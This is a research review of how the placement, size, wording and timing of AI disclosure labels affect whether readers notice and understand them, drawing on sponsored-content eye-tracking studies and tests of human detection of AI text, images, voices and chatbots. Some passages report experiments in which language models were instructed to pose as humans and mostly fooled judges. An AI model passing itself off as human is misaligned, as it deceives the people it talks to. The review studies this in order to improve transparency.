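# Where AI identity disclosures should appear so that people notice them

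## From a label on the screen to a reader who knows

An AI disclosure is a notice that a machine is taking part in a conversation, or has made or altered a text, image, video or recording. Publishers, platforms and chatbot companies now attach these notices to much of what they put out, some voluntarily and some because the law requires it. The notices are meant to tell people what they are dealing with. Whether people end up knowing depends on where the notice is placed, when and how often it appears, and how it is worded, all of which researchers can test.

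Suppose a news site publishes an article written by a language model and prints "AI-generated" in small grey type above the headline, but most readers go straight to the headline and finish the article believing that a journalist wrote it. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation with an image. The study gave 2,870 British adults the same real news article, illustrated with either a press photograph or a closely matched AI image. Some of those who got the AI image also had a line beneath it identifying it as "AI-generated" and naming the tool. Readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. When asked afterwards whether the image was AI-generated, 51.6 percent of those who had the label said yes, compared with 45.8 percent of those who saw the same image without it. Among those who saw the genuine photograph, which had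 no credit, 47.2 percent said yes, so even the figure for the unlabelled AI image looks more like guessing than detection.

That line under the picture is an AI authorship label, a notice attached to a piece of content. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) lists YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" and Meta's "AI Info" among the platforms' current practices. The Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* quotes a longer label that the Philippine news outlet Rappler puts on its automatic article summaries: "This is an AI generated summarisation, which may have errors." An AI identity disclosure is about the party a person is dealing with, such as a chatbot or an automated account. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested one in a political conversation, where a card shown before the chat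 and a banner that stayed on the screen throughout identified the chatbot as AI.

California requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice when people could otherwise mistake a companion chatbot for a human, and has separate rules for automated accounts and AI-made media. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users are informed in a "clear and distinguishable" manner that they are interacting with an AI system.

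Direct tests of AI notices are recent, and much of the older evidence comes from sponsored content, also known as native advertising. This is paid material made to look like the editorial articles or personal posts around it, often down to the typeface, so that a small label is the only reliable difference. The US Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure, but publishers choose their own words and formats, which has given researchers many labels to test, from "paid advertising" to "partner content". Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* describes a test in which fewer than 10 percent of a representative sample of 800 Americans recognised a labelled article as commercial. AI labels face a similar problem, because readers have to notice a few small words to correct the first impression the format gives them.

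### What has to happen, and how researchers measure it

It takes five steps for a disclosure to inform someone, and some people drop out at each one. The publisher has to display it in a form the person can perceive. The person then has to notice it, understand it, apply it to the content in front of them, and remember it for as long as the knowledge matters.

A label visible on the page may still not reach blind and low-vision users, although display seems the easiest to verify because checking only requires opening the page and looking. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) reports interviews with sighted, blind and low-vision people. Eight sighted participants pointed out watermarks on AI-made media, but none of the blind or low-vision participants did. One of them said, "It says the AI-generated content, but we cannot see it." Screen-reading software has no text to read aloud when a watermark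 exists only as pixels.

Researchers measure whether people notice a label by tracking their eyes or by asking them. An eye tracker records fixations, when the gaze rests on a point, and saccades, the jumps between them. By marking off the label's area, researchers can see who looked at it and for how long. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) placed disclosures such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool" at the top of news articles, but computed their gaze measures over the disclosure and article together. In interviews, six of the 40 participants reported that they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, although they had been told to read it before the article. The researchers left those six out of the analysis, which suited a study of reading effort, so the remaining results describe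 people who read the label.

Readers can look at a label without realising that they are reading an advertisement, and apparently they don't always need to look directly at it to benefit. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans ran an eye-tracking experiment on sponsored articles, summarised in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. At least 40 percent of viewers looked at the label in every position they tested, but only 17 percent of participants identified the article as advertising. In *Invisible transparency*, Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2023) studied 177 people who viewed political advertisements on Facebook. Most never fixated on the disclaimer, however prominent it was, but recall of the disclaimer and recognition of the advertisement were both higher with the most prominent version. Gaze data alone would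 not have shown this benefit. Perhaps people saw the larger disclaimer in their peripheral vision, or the minority who looked at it got more out of it.

Testing whether people understand a label requires a question they could answer only if they understood it. A separate eye-tracking experiment with 120 people, also titled *Invisible transparency*, asked Facebook users to identify who had paid for a political advertisement. They had looked at the disclosure meant to tell them, but its wording did not help them understand who the sponsor was. AI labels can also be misunderstood. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, report that people often take "AI-generated" to mean that a machine did everything, even when a human wrote the text and used AI to polish it.

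People can also understand a label but apply it to the wrong thing. One reader in the experiment by Adena and colleagues saw the line under the picture and concluded that the whole article was AI-generated. In feeds, people can remember seeing labels but forget which items carried them. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), a study of warnings about the accuracy of headlines, found that about 90 percent of participants remembered seeing warning labels, but on average they correctly recalled only 60 percent of the headlines that had carried one. A reader who remembered AI labels this way would know that some posts were AI-made but be unsure which.

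Memory is the step that surveys measure most often, by asking people whether they saw a label and what it was. These answers need a comparison group as much as any other measure. In the chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 97.8 percent of the people who saw the AI notice remembered it, but 29.5 percent of the control group also said they remembered a notice, though they had seen none.

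Comparing people who noticed a label with people who did not cannot replace a control group. Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels*, showed 2,424 people a trade union's advertisement with 17 different labels or uses of labels. Most people missed most of the text labels. Those who noticed one understood the advertiser's goals better, but attentive people may be more likely to notice a label and also better at understanding those goals without one.

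### Recall and recognition

Recognition means correctly concluding that an article is an advertisement or that its author is a machine. To measure it, Amazeen (2021), in *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era*, showed readers a sponsored article under the *New York Times* masthead, with "Sponsored Content by" and a company's name in place of a reporter's byline. Readers then wrote down what they had been thinking as they read. After a short distracting task, they answered whether they had noticed any advertising on the page, and those who said yes explained where it was and how they knew. Two trained coders counted everyone whose written answers clearly showed they had understood that the article was an advertisement, including people who had answered no to the direct question.

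Control readers saw the same articles under a reporter's byline. In an online study, 20 percent of readers with the label recognised the advertisement, compared with 2 percent of the control group. In a smaller laboratory study, the figures were 22 percent and zero. These gaps probably overstate the label's own effect, because half the readers with the label were told to read carefully and expect questions, while all control readers were told to read only as long as the article held their interest.

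Readers can recall a disclosure without recognizing the advertising. They may remember the words "partner content", for example, but not know that they mean advertising. Readers can also recognize advertising without seeing the label, by working out from a flattering tone that a company paid for the piece. The Covert Advertising Recognition and Effects model, which Wojdynski and Evans proposed, distinguishes "top-down" recognition, which starts from the disclosure, from "bottom-up" recognition, which starts from the content and its setting. Chatbots are an extreme case of bottom-up recognition. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98 to 99 percent of people in every group, including the one without a notice, said they had talked with an AI chatbot.

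Recognition rates also depend on how the question is asked. Amazeen's open-ended question misses readers who knew but did not think to mention it. Adena and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question with no "unsure" option, which counts correct guesses as knowledge. This difference explains part of the gap between Amazeen's baseline, near zero, and Adena and colleagues' baseline, near 46 percent, and it makes raw recognition rates from different studies hard to compare.

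### The share newly informed

The baseline is the share of people who recognise the content's nature when there is no label. A label can inform only the others, and a fair measure of its work divides the gain in recognition by the share who did not already know:

share newly informed = (recognition with the label − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

Suppose that 40 percent of readers recognise an article as AI-written without a label and 52 percent recognise it with one. Of every 100 readers, 60 would not have recognised it without the label, and the label informed 12 of them, or 20 percent. If 80 percent had recognised the article without a label, the same 12-point gain would mean that the label informed 12 of the remaining 20, or 60 percent.

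Economists call this quantity the persuasion rate. Jun and Lee (2025) explain in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* that the formula assumes the message turns nobody away from the belief it promotes. Here that means the label misleads nobody who would otherwise have known. The assumption usually seems safe, but a vague label could violate it. For example, a reader who had correctly judged an article to be machine-written might see "edited with AI tools" and decide that a person wrote it.

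If that happens, the formula gives only a lower bound. In the invented example, the recognition rates alone are compatible with any true share from 20 percent to about 87 percent (52 ÷ 60). At the upper end, all 52 readers who recognise the labelled article would be among the 60 who needed telling, and the label would have misled the other 40, who needed no help. A real label is very unlikely to do that, but group averages cannot rule it out, because no experiment can show the same person the same article for the first time both with and without a label.

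For the labelled AI image, the formula gives (51.6 − 45.8) ÷ 54.2, or about 11 percent. Guessing affects how to interpret this figure but not its size. If the baseline consists entirely of guesses, and readers the label did not reach guess "AI" at the same 45.8 percent rate, 11 percent is the share of all readers who learned the image's origin from the label. The formula is nearly useless for the chatbot, where the baseline is 98 percent. Only two people in a hundred remain to be informed, so a one-point fluctuation in the sample would move the result by 50 points.

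### Where the comparison with advertising may fail

An advertising label discloses that somebody paid to persuade the reader, while an AI label discloses only who or what is speaking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr separated the effects of these two kinds of disclosure in an experiment where a chatbot argued for a policy with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, by 13.1 points with a notice identifying it as AI, and by 6.3 points when the notice also disclosed its persuasive purpose and its instructions. Nearly all participants already knew they were talking to a machine, so the experiment cannot show whether learning this would have changed the result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also exclude AI-made posts in feeds from their conclusion. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings about advertising labels apply to AI labels.

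Findings about whether readers notice sponsorship labels should apply to AI labels better than findings about whether readers understand them, because size, contrast and position affect what people see before they read the words. Understanding is harder to compare. A company either paid for an article or did not, but AI involvement ranges from a corrected comma to a whole text, which makes "correct recognition" harder to define.

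Readers also have less to fall back on when an AI label fails. An article about mobile banking that keeps naming one bank gives an alert reader a hint that it is sponsored. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found no evidence that viewers could reliably tell AI-generated faces from human-made ones by the face alone. When the experimenters mislabeled a face, viewers' responses matched the label better than the face's true origin. The paper also cites earlier work in which people often treated content without a warning as if someone had verified it. If AI labels work the same way, a missing label could make readers trust a synthetic picture more than they would if no site used labels.

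## What people recognise when there is no label

Without a label, few people recognise most kinds of AI-made material. Published accuracy rates overstate how many do, because someone guessing between "AI" and "human" will be right about half the time.

### Text, pictures and voices

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made content from human work. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people could beat chance. In six, with 916 participants, the researchers concluded that people could. Ramos also extracted 34 accuracy estimates and calculated a margin of error for each. Eight were clearly above 50 percent: all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text.

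The count for text somewhat understates how well people do. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of raters, and about half of the text studies had fewer than 25. Two admissions raters spotted AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, but their results don't count as clearly above chance because no pair of raters could meet that standard. Still, most of the larger studies in the review also found that people have difficulty recognising AI text. A group of 151 consumers judged restaurant reviews with 53.2 percent accuracy, and 565 Americans did no better than chance at telling social media bots from people. In the large text study with the highest accuracy, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of a story 66 percent of the time.

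Earlier studies of text found similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviewers who suspect that AI wrote a book, cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. Poetry readers did slightly worse than chance and preferred the rhythm of the AI-written poems. However, people who use language models every day for their own writing identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the phrases that gave it away. A website read mostly by such people would therefore have an audience better able to recognise unlabelled AI text than a general newspaper's.

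How often people recognise AI pictures without a label also depends on the software that made them. In one experiment that Ramos lists, 104 adults recognised 63.7 percent of AI images overall but only 29 percent of those made by one generator, FLUX.1-dev. A publisher that tested its readers on last year's pictures could not rely on the result for this year's.

AI voices are easier to recognise, at least for people who are listening for a fake. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played short clips to 300 listeners who had first heard examples of real and cloned voices. Half the clips were real recordings and half were clones made with the commercial service ElevenLabs. The listeners called 60.8 percent of the clones AI, but also called 32.6 percent of the real voices AI.

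We can use the second figure to correct the first for guessing. If listeners either recognise a clone or guess, and those who guess say "AI" as often as people say it about real voices, then the share who recognised the clone is (60.8 − 32.6) ÷ (100 − 32.6), or about 42 percent. This is the formula for the share newly informed, with the false-alarm rate in place of the baseline. The same correction reduces the baseline in Adena and colleagues' news experiment to zero.

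The rate is probably even lower than 42 percent in an ordinary phone call, where nobody has asked the listener to judge the voice. In a separate test, Barrington and colleagues asked 304 other listeners whether two clips came from the same speaker, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, listeners said they were the same person about 80 percent of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones can sound as real as human recordings. However, they had removed breaths and hesitations from both, which may have made the human voices sound less human.

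### Conversation partners

Conversation seems to help people very little in recognising AI, even though it lets them ask questions, which a paragraph or a picture does not. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), groups of three worked on a task by text chat. Some groups included one or two AI agents, which the researchers did not disclose. Afterwards, each of the 786 human participants judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI, or answered "not sure".

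Participants judged 32 percent of their AI teammates to be AI and 52 percent to be human. They also judged 28 percent of their human teammates to be AI. After correction for guessing, about 6 percent of the judgements of AI teammates reflect real recognition, and the margin of error includes zero. Participants who scored higher on a test of AI literacy did no better.

Yet a statistical model that Yan and colleagues fitted to the chat logs identified the AI in 95 percent of the groups that had two humans and one machine. The AI agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a wider vocabulary and a more positive tone than the humans did. Participants instead became suspicious of quick replies and scripted-sounding phrasing, which were poor guides to who was a machine.

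One explanation is that the participants had no reason to suspect anything until the researchers asked. The judges in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) did have a reason. They exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, knowing that exactly one was human, and then chose which one they thought was human. Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 instead of the real person 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56 percent of the time. Judges could usually spot a weaker program, and picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 percent of the time.

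In a replication that gave judges more time, with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 still won 59 percent of its games. Most judges made small talk, which the models are good at. Judges who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were right more often, but few people would talk to a stranger like that outside a test.

The persona instructions made a large difference, however. Without them, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games and LLaMa-3.1 only 38 percent, although both were still told to pass as human. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran a stricter version of the game with the older GPT-4, and only one participant mistook it for the human. Both results fit the view that people recognise a model more often when it writes in its default manner than when it follows a designed persona. A shop's assistant with no invented personality may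 therefore be easier to recognise than a companion chatbot with a name and a life story, so the company that writes the instructions has some control over how much its users need a label. The difference matters in California, where the companion-chatbot rule depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled.

### When the label contradicts the face

If people cannot tell from the content whether AI made it, they should tend to believe the label, even when it is wrong. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues looked for evidence of this in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. They first had 169 people rate synthetic faces, from a pool of 320, on a scale from definitely human to definitely AI, and then selected the 82 that raters most reliably judged to be artificial.

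Another thirty people then looked at 240 faces in a laboratory, for four seconds each. Half the faces were synthetic and half were photographs of real people. Each face was labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label, and some of the labels were false. Electrodes on the scalp recorded small changes in voltage, which researchers average over many trials to find the brain's typical response to an event.

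The study measured three parts of that response. The N2, roughly 200 to 350 milliseconds after the face appears, grows when people register something unexpected or relevant. The P3, which follows it, grows when they reinterpret what they see, and the late positive potential reflects emotional engagement. None of the three differed between synthetic and real faces. The N2 tended to be larger when a label was present, most clearly when the label was true, and the P3 tended to be larger when the label was false. The late positive potential did not change with the label.

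Labels had a clearer effect on eye movements. On synthetic faces, a label led to about 4 percent more fixations, each about 5 percent shorter, so total viewing time hardly changed. On real faces, the number of fixations barely changed. The label sat inside the area the researchers counted as the face, so some of the extra fixations may have come from people reading it. But reading alone would not explain why the extra fixations occurred mainly on synthetic faces.

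This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The label effects on the brain were small, and their margins of error included zero. A larger P3 for false labels is also hard to reconcile with the claim that viewers had no idea of a face's origin, because viewers whose brains respond differently to a false label must have picked up some hint that it was false. The hint may have been easy to find, because the researchers deliberately chose faces that looked artificial and the two sets of pictures differed in background and clothing. The laboratory study used 120 synthetic faces, so at least 38 were either repeats or had not passed the first test. Mitrevska and colleagues did find that viewers' eye movements varied with a face's true origin, with slightly shorter fixations on synthetic faces whether or not they had a label.

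The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that people took in the label and kept inspecting the picture with it in mind. The cues in the face did not produce a response strong enough to detect alongside the label's effect. Participants also had to rate every face for AI involvement, so unlike someone scrolling through a feed, they had a reason to read each label.

### Labels that confirm and labels that inform

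Readers who already suspect that an article is an advertisement, or that a machine wrote it, will look for a notice and can find one in small type at the bottom of the page. Readers who suspect nothing have no reason to search, so they will learn the truth only if the notice is placed where they are already looking.

Labels that confirm a reader's suspicion can work better for advertising than for AI-made content. A brand name or flattering tone can make a reader suspect an advert, and the reader can then scroll up and find "sponsored" above the headline. The purpose of AI-made content doesn't reveal how it was made, because people use the same tools to write recipes, condolences and football reports.

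Almost none of the readers in Amazeen's control group recognised the sponsored articles as sponsored, despite whatever hints the text contained. Cues in the content help only people who read with some suspicion, and most people don't read the news that way.

A general notice that some of a site's material comes from AI leaves people to search for cues, while a label on the particular item or conversation spares them the search. What they find depends on how well someone has hidden the cues. In an experiment by Kober and colleagues, reported in Ramos, participants who had been warned that their chat partner might be a machine identified it correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who did not know. The study had only 21 participants, all women. The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments had a much stronger warning, because they knew that one of the two was a machine,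 but they still chose the wrong one more often than not when GPT-4.5 played its persona. A warning may also lead people to mistake more humans for machines.

### The chat window that everyone takes for a bot

A reasonable objection to notices is that anyone who opens a chat window on a bank's website now expects a bot, so they learn nothing from being told. The EU's AI Act reflects a version of this argument by exempting systems that are obviously artificial to a reasonably observant person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also seems to support the objection, since nearly everyone in it recognised the chatbot without a notice.

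None of these experiments used a real company's chat window, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But the objection is probably right about many such windows. In those, the setting suggests that the customer is talking to an AI, just as a brand name suggests that a reader is looking at an advertisement, and the label only has to confirm it.

Expecting a bot is different from recognising one. If bots answer 80 of every 100 chats at a shop and staff answer the rest, a customer who assumes every chat is with a bot will be right 80 times without recognising anything, and wrong about the 20 chats with staff. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared different notices, not human and machine partners, so their experiment cannot show whether the same people would also have mistaken a human for a bot. The assumption is least reliable when a conversation passes between a bot and an employee, which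 is when a customer deciding whether to complain or share something private may most want to know which one is replying.

General awareness also transfers badly to other settings. The adults in Yan and colleagues' chat groups had surely heard of chatbots, but almost none of them could recognise one when it was their teammate. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently improved accuracy. Some judges were misled by their ideas of what bots are like, and decided that ELIZA was human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. Following that advice would make people doubt everyone a little more, but it wouldn't help them tell which stranger was a machine.

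## Position and prominence on a page or feed

Most publishers label sponsored articles at the top of the page, above the headline. In two experiments published in 2016, Wojdynski and Evans found that this position performed worse than the two others they tested.

### Above the headline or below it

In the first experiment, 242 people read a web page containing a news story and a sponsored article that quoted an executive of a fictitious company. The sponsored article had one of four labels ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" or "presented by"), placed at the top, middle or bottom of the page. The University of Georgia reports that only 17 readers, or 7 percent, identified the article as advertising. Readers were seven times as likely to recognise it when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it used "brand voice" or "presented by".

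Each version had only about 20 readers, too few to show which combination was best, though the experiment can still compare all the top labels with all the middle labels. The wording result also rests on only 17 people. If half the readers saw the clearer words, a sevenfold difference means roughly 15 people against two, or 12 percent against 2 percent. In Amazeen's later online study, 2 percent of readers recognised sponsored articles that had no label, so "brand voice" may have barely helped readers recognise the advertising.

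In Wojdynski and Evans's second experiment, which used an eye tracker, 90 percent of viewers looked at the label when it was in the middle of the page, compared with 60 percent when it was at the bottom and 40 percent when it was at the top. Laboratory samples for eye tracking are usually small, so the ranking of the three positions is more reliable than the exact percentages. In both experiments, readers recognised the advertisement more often when the label was in the middle. According to the paper's abstract, labels at the bottom also increased recognition.

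If the three groups in the second experiment were the same size, about 63 percent of all participants looked at a label. Only 17 percent recognised the advertisement, so at least 46 percent looked at a label and still did not recognise the advertisement.

People may miss a label at the very top of a page partly because of banner blindness. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025) traces the term to a 1998 study by Benway, who found that web users missed even useful items close to an article if they looked like banner advertisements. The strip above a headline often holds the site's logo, menus and a banner, so readers can easily overlook a small label there along with the rest.

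*The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure and Advertising Recognition* (Mule, 2020) reviews research showing that people tend to scan a web page in the shape of an F, across the top and then down the left side. Many readers start the F at the headline, so they may miss a label above it. A label in the middle of the text interrupts them because they have to cross it to get from one paragraph to the next.

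Wojdynski and Evans tested this explanation with a mediation analysis and concluded that position affects recognition by changing attention to the label. But they randomized only the label's position, not whether people looked at it, so the experiment is stronger evidence that position affects who looks than that looking causes recognition.

Mule's own experiment gives the middle position less support. Eighty-seven students at the University of Cape Town read a news story about the restaurant chain Nando's while an eye tracker followed their gaze. A third had the label "Sponsored by Nando's" in the middle of the story, a third had it at the bottom and a third had no label. Everyone who had a label looked at it, for about the same time in both positions. Yet 86 percent of the middle group later reported noticing it, compared with 59 percent of the bottom group.

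Some of those reports were wrong, because 28 percent of the students who were shown no label also said they had noticed one. After correction for guessing, about 81 percent of the middle group and 43 percent of the bottom group remembered the label. The middle position apparently helped people remember it, even though it did not make them look longer.

Mule found no significant difference in recognition of the advertisement between students who had a label in the middle and those who had one at the bottom, or between students with a label and those without. The groups had only 29 people each, so the study could easily have missed a 20-point difference. The label may also have added little because the Nando's branding already identified the advertisement. Students who looked longer at the branding were more likely to recognise the advertisement, and at least 48 percent of those with a label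 recognised it, far more than in Wojdynski and Evans's experiments. The result casts doubt on the advantage of the middle over the bottom, but not on the weakness of the top, because Mule did not test a label above the headline.

People probably notice labels at the bottom of an article more often in laboratory studies than elsewhere. Participants who expect questions have a reason to read to the end. Many people reading at home stop after a few paragraphs, so they would never see a label below the last one.

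### When reading has already begun

People see a label in the middle of an article only after they have started reading. If they assumed that a journalist wrote the story, they have to reconsider what they have already read. Those who stop before the label never learn that AI was involved. The delay could also be a legal problem in the European Union, where people must receive the notice no later than their first exposure to the content.

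The delay may be shorter than the word "middle" suggests. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, describe the two more effective positions in the earlier study as "immediately or well after the beginning of the content". A label can therefore come early and still be below the headline. Amazeen's 2021 experiments used a similar position, in the byline, and found higher recognition than most studies, though the instructions to read carefully may explain this.

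A publisher can also keep the label at the top and add a second one in the middle of the text. Wojdynski and Evans found that 40 percent of viewers looked at a label at the top and 90 percent at one in the middle. Together, the two labels would reach 90 percent of readers if everyone who notices the top one also notices the middle one, or 94 percent if noticing one is unrelated to noticing the other. In both cases the top label adds few readers to the total, but it informs 40 percent of readers before they begin and is the only one that people who leave early can see.

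Wojdynski and Evans gave each reader only one label, so this sum is a prediction. Readers who had seen the top label might skip the second, but they would need it least. The case for two labels seems strong for long articles, but a short post has no middle in which to put the second.

### Size, contrast and a box

Amazeen and Wojdynski tested how a label should look. In early 2017, the polling company YouGov showed a representative sample of 800 Americans an article about mobile banking. Most were shown it as an advertisement sponsored by Bank of America, on a page from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* or the news site Vox. The researchers varied the label's prominence and wording, and whether the bank's logo appeared beside it.

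The less prominent label was thin, light grey text on white, 16 pixels high. Its contrast with the background was about 1.9 to 1, below the minimum of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text in web accessibility guidelines. The more prominent label was 28 pixels high and slightly heavier, in a red box with a shadow. Overall, 9 percent of the people who saw a labelled advertisement recognised it.

| Feature | Version | Readers who recognised the advertisement |
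|---|---|---|
| Prominence | Light grey text | 5.5% |
| Prominence | Larger text in a red box | 11.0% |
| Words | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| Words | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| Words | "Paid advertisement from" and the sponsor's name | 12.0% |
| Logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| Logo | Present | 10.5% |

Each figure in the table averages over the other two features. The red box doubled recognition, and clear words more than tripled it. Chance could explain the logo's effect. The more prominent label differed from the other in size, weight, colour, framing and shadow, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences helped.

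About 60 other participants saw the same article with a reporter's byline and an ordinary display advertisement in the middle. Two of them said that the whole article was advertising, which gives a baseline of about 3 percent. Against that baseline, the grey labels informed about 2 percent of the readers who would not otherwise have known that the article was advertising, and the boxed labels about 8 percent. "Partner content" informed almost nobody, which agrees with what Wojdynski and Evans found for "brand voice". These estimates are rough because two people are too few to fix a baseline.

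Combining the good features helps more than any one of them. If their effects add up as the researchers' statistical model assumes, a boxed label with the clearest words and the logo would have made just under 19 percent of readers aware, compared with about 2 percent for a grey "partner content" label without a logo. Even the combined label would have left about four readers in five unaware.

The true shares may be somewhat higher, because Amazeen and Wojdynski first asked whether there was any advertising on the page, and some people may have taken this to mean banners and answered no. The label's position may also have lowered recognition. One participant who understood the label wrote that "the top of the page said it was a paid advertisement", and Wojdynski and Evans found that the fewest people look there. A boxed label lower on the page might work better, but neither study tested that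 combination.

Older people and people with less education were also less likely to recognise the advertisement, even when the label was prominent. With education and other characteristics held constant, the odds of recognising it fell by about 3 percent with each year of age, so a 60-year-old had roughly half the odds of a 40-year-old. A publisher that tests a label only on students or its own staff will probably overestimate how well it works.

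Research on advertising also suggests that more prominent disclosures help, though some people still miss them. The Federal Trade Commission commissioned eye-tracking tests in 2014 and 2015 in which one group saw real search and native advertisements and another saw the same advertisements with improved labels. The National Law Review's *Reading between blurred lines* reports that the changes included replacing "Sponsored" with "Ad" and altering colours, fonts and background shading. The agency concluded that such techniques "can greatly increase the likelihood" that people recognise advertisements. But the tests had only 48 participants, and a "significant percentage" still did not recognise the advertisements with improved labels.

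*Consumer Responses to Covert Marketing Communications* (2022) reports an experiment with 600 American internet users, who judged the sponsorship more transparent when the label read "advertisement" than when it read "brand voice". A judgement about transparency is weaker evidence than recognition, because a person can call a page transparent without understanding what it is.

Jost and colleagues found that a disclaimer they designed themselves worked better on Facebook than either of the platform's own formats. The older format showed only the word "Sponsored". The newer one also said who had paid, but this evidently did not make up for its small text.

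AI labels would probably benefit from the same design changes, but an "AI-generated" label in a red box might not inform 8 percent of readers. That figure depends on how readers understood an advertising label and on what else in the article hinted at a sponsor.

### Phones and feeds

Small screens seem to make labels less effective. In Amazeen's laboratory study, 82 students read an article on either an iPhone 8 or a computer with a 22-inch monitor, assigned at random. Five percent of the phone users (two people) recognised the advertisement, compared with 23 percent of the computer users (ten people). Both percentages include control readers who had no label.

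Even among phone users told to read carefully, 9 percent recognised the advertisement, compared with 12 percent of computer users told to read only as long as they were interested. When Amazeen adjusted for how often the students read news and how credible they found the *New York Times*, the overall statistical model narrowly missed significance, and Amazeen concluded that the evidence for a device effect was insufficient. Lower recognition on phones is still plausible, because the first swipe can push a label above the headline off the screen.

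Unlike a page, a social media feed has no fixed top or middle, and people decide within seconds whether to stop scrolling. Two studies appear to disagree about whether people look more at native advertisements, which are made to resemble the content around them, or at conventional ones. De Keyzer, Dens and De Pelsmacker tracked the eyes of 90 people on Facebook and found that a native advertisement attracted more and longer looks than a banner (*The Processing of Native Advertising Compared to Banner Advertising*). Aribarg and Schwartz found that a conventional display advertisement on news pages drew more visual attention than a native one, although the native one got more clicks (*Native advertising in online news*).

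Position probably explains much of the difference. Aribarg and Schwartz controlled for where the advertisement appeared on the page, whereas banners on Facebook normally sit beside the posts. An item that looks different from its surroundings may attract more attention in the reader's path but not at the edge of the screen. If the same is true of labels, a contrasting box will help more inside a feed or article than in a margin. However, Aribarg and Schwartz's account of attention changed between versions. In the abstract of their earlier working paper, which appears in Public Citizen's *Study Finds Consumers Have Harder Time Avoiding Native Ads*, they attributed the success of native advertisements to people finding them harder to avoid. They also reported that people recognised the advertised brands better when the disclosures were more prominent, even if they didn't click.

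*Blending in or standing out?* comes closer to ordinary scrolling. The researchers asked 152 regular Instagram users to look through an imitation feed for up to 110 seconds as if it were their own. The feed held 29 posts, eight of them sponsored. Participants saw it on a 24-inch monitor, so the experiment reproduces the content of a phone feed but not its size.

Participants rested their gaze on a sponsored post five times on average, compared with 6.5 times for an ordinary post. Viewing time differed much less, by about a quarter of a second out of more than seven seconds. Within sponsored posts, people who looked at the picture rested their gaze on it 3.7 times on average, while those who looked at the profile name and photograph rested their gaze there only 1.3 times. Instagram puts the word "Sponsored" near the profile name. A notice on the picture would be closer to where people look,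 though the experiment did not test one.

The researchers also examined what happened when participants looked first at a post's label or at a button such as "shop now". Of their 128 statistical tests, 24 reached the usual threshold for significance, about four times as many as chance would produce. In most of the results they counted as significant or nearly so, people who saw the label or button first spent less time on the rest of the post. This suggests that a label can work very quickly in a feed if people see it. It doesn't prove that they read it, because an experienced user may recognise its shape and position and move on.

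Afterwards, the participants watched recordings of their own gaze and explained what they had been thinking. As signs of advertising, they mentioned how openly the picture displayed a product 178 times, the label 95 times, brand logos used as profile pictures 81 times and buttons 77 times. A post with an AI-generated picture may have none of the other cues, leaving people with only the label, which is in a part of the post they barely look at.

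A much larger experiment gives reason to doubt that weak labels do harm. *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* reports on more than 200,000 users of a mobile restaurant-search service, who saw paid listings with different formats and degrees of disclosure. Their clicks gave no evidence that the usual formats deceived them. According to the paper, the advertisements worked because people saw them and later clicked on the restaurant's ordinary listing, which suggests that they were considering the restaurant rather than clicking by mistake.

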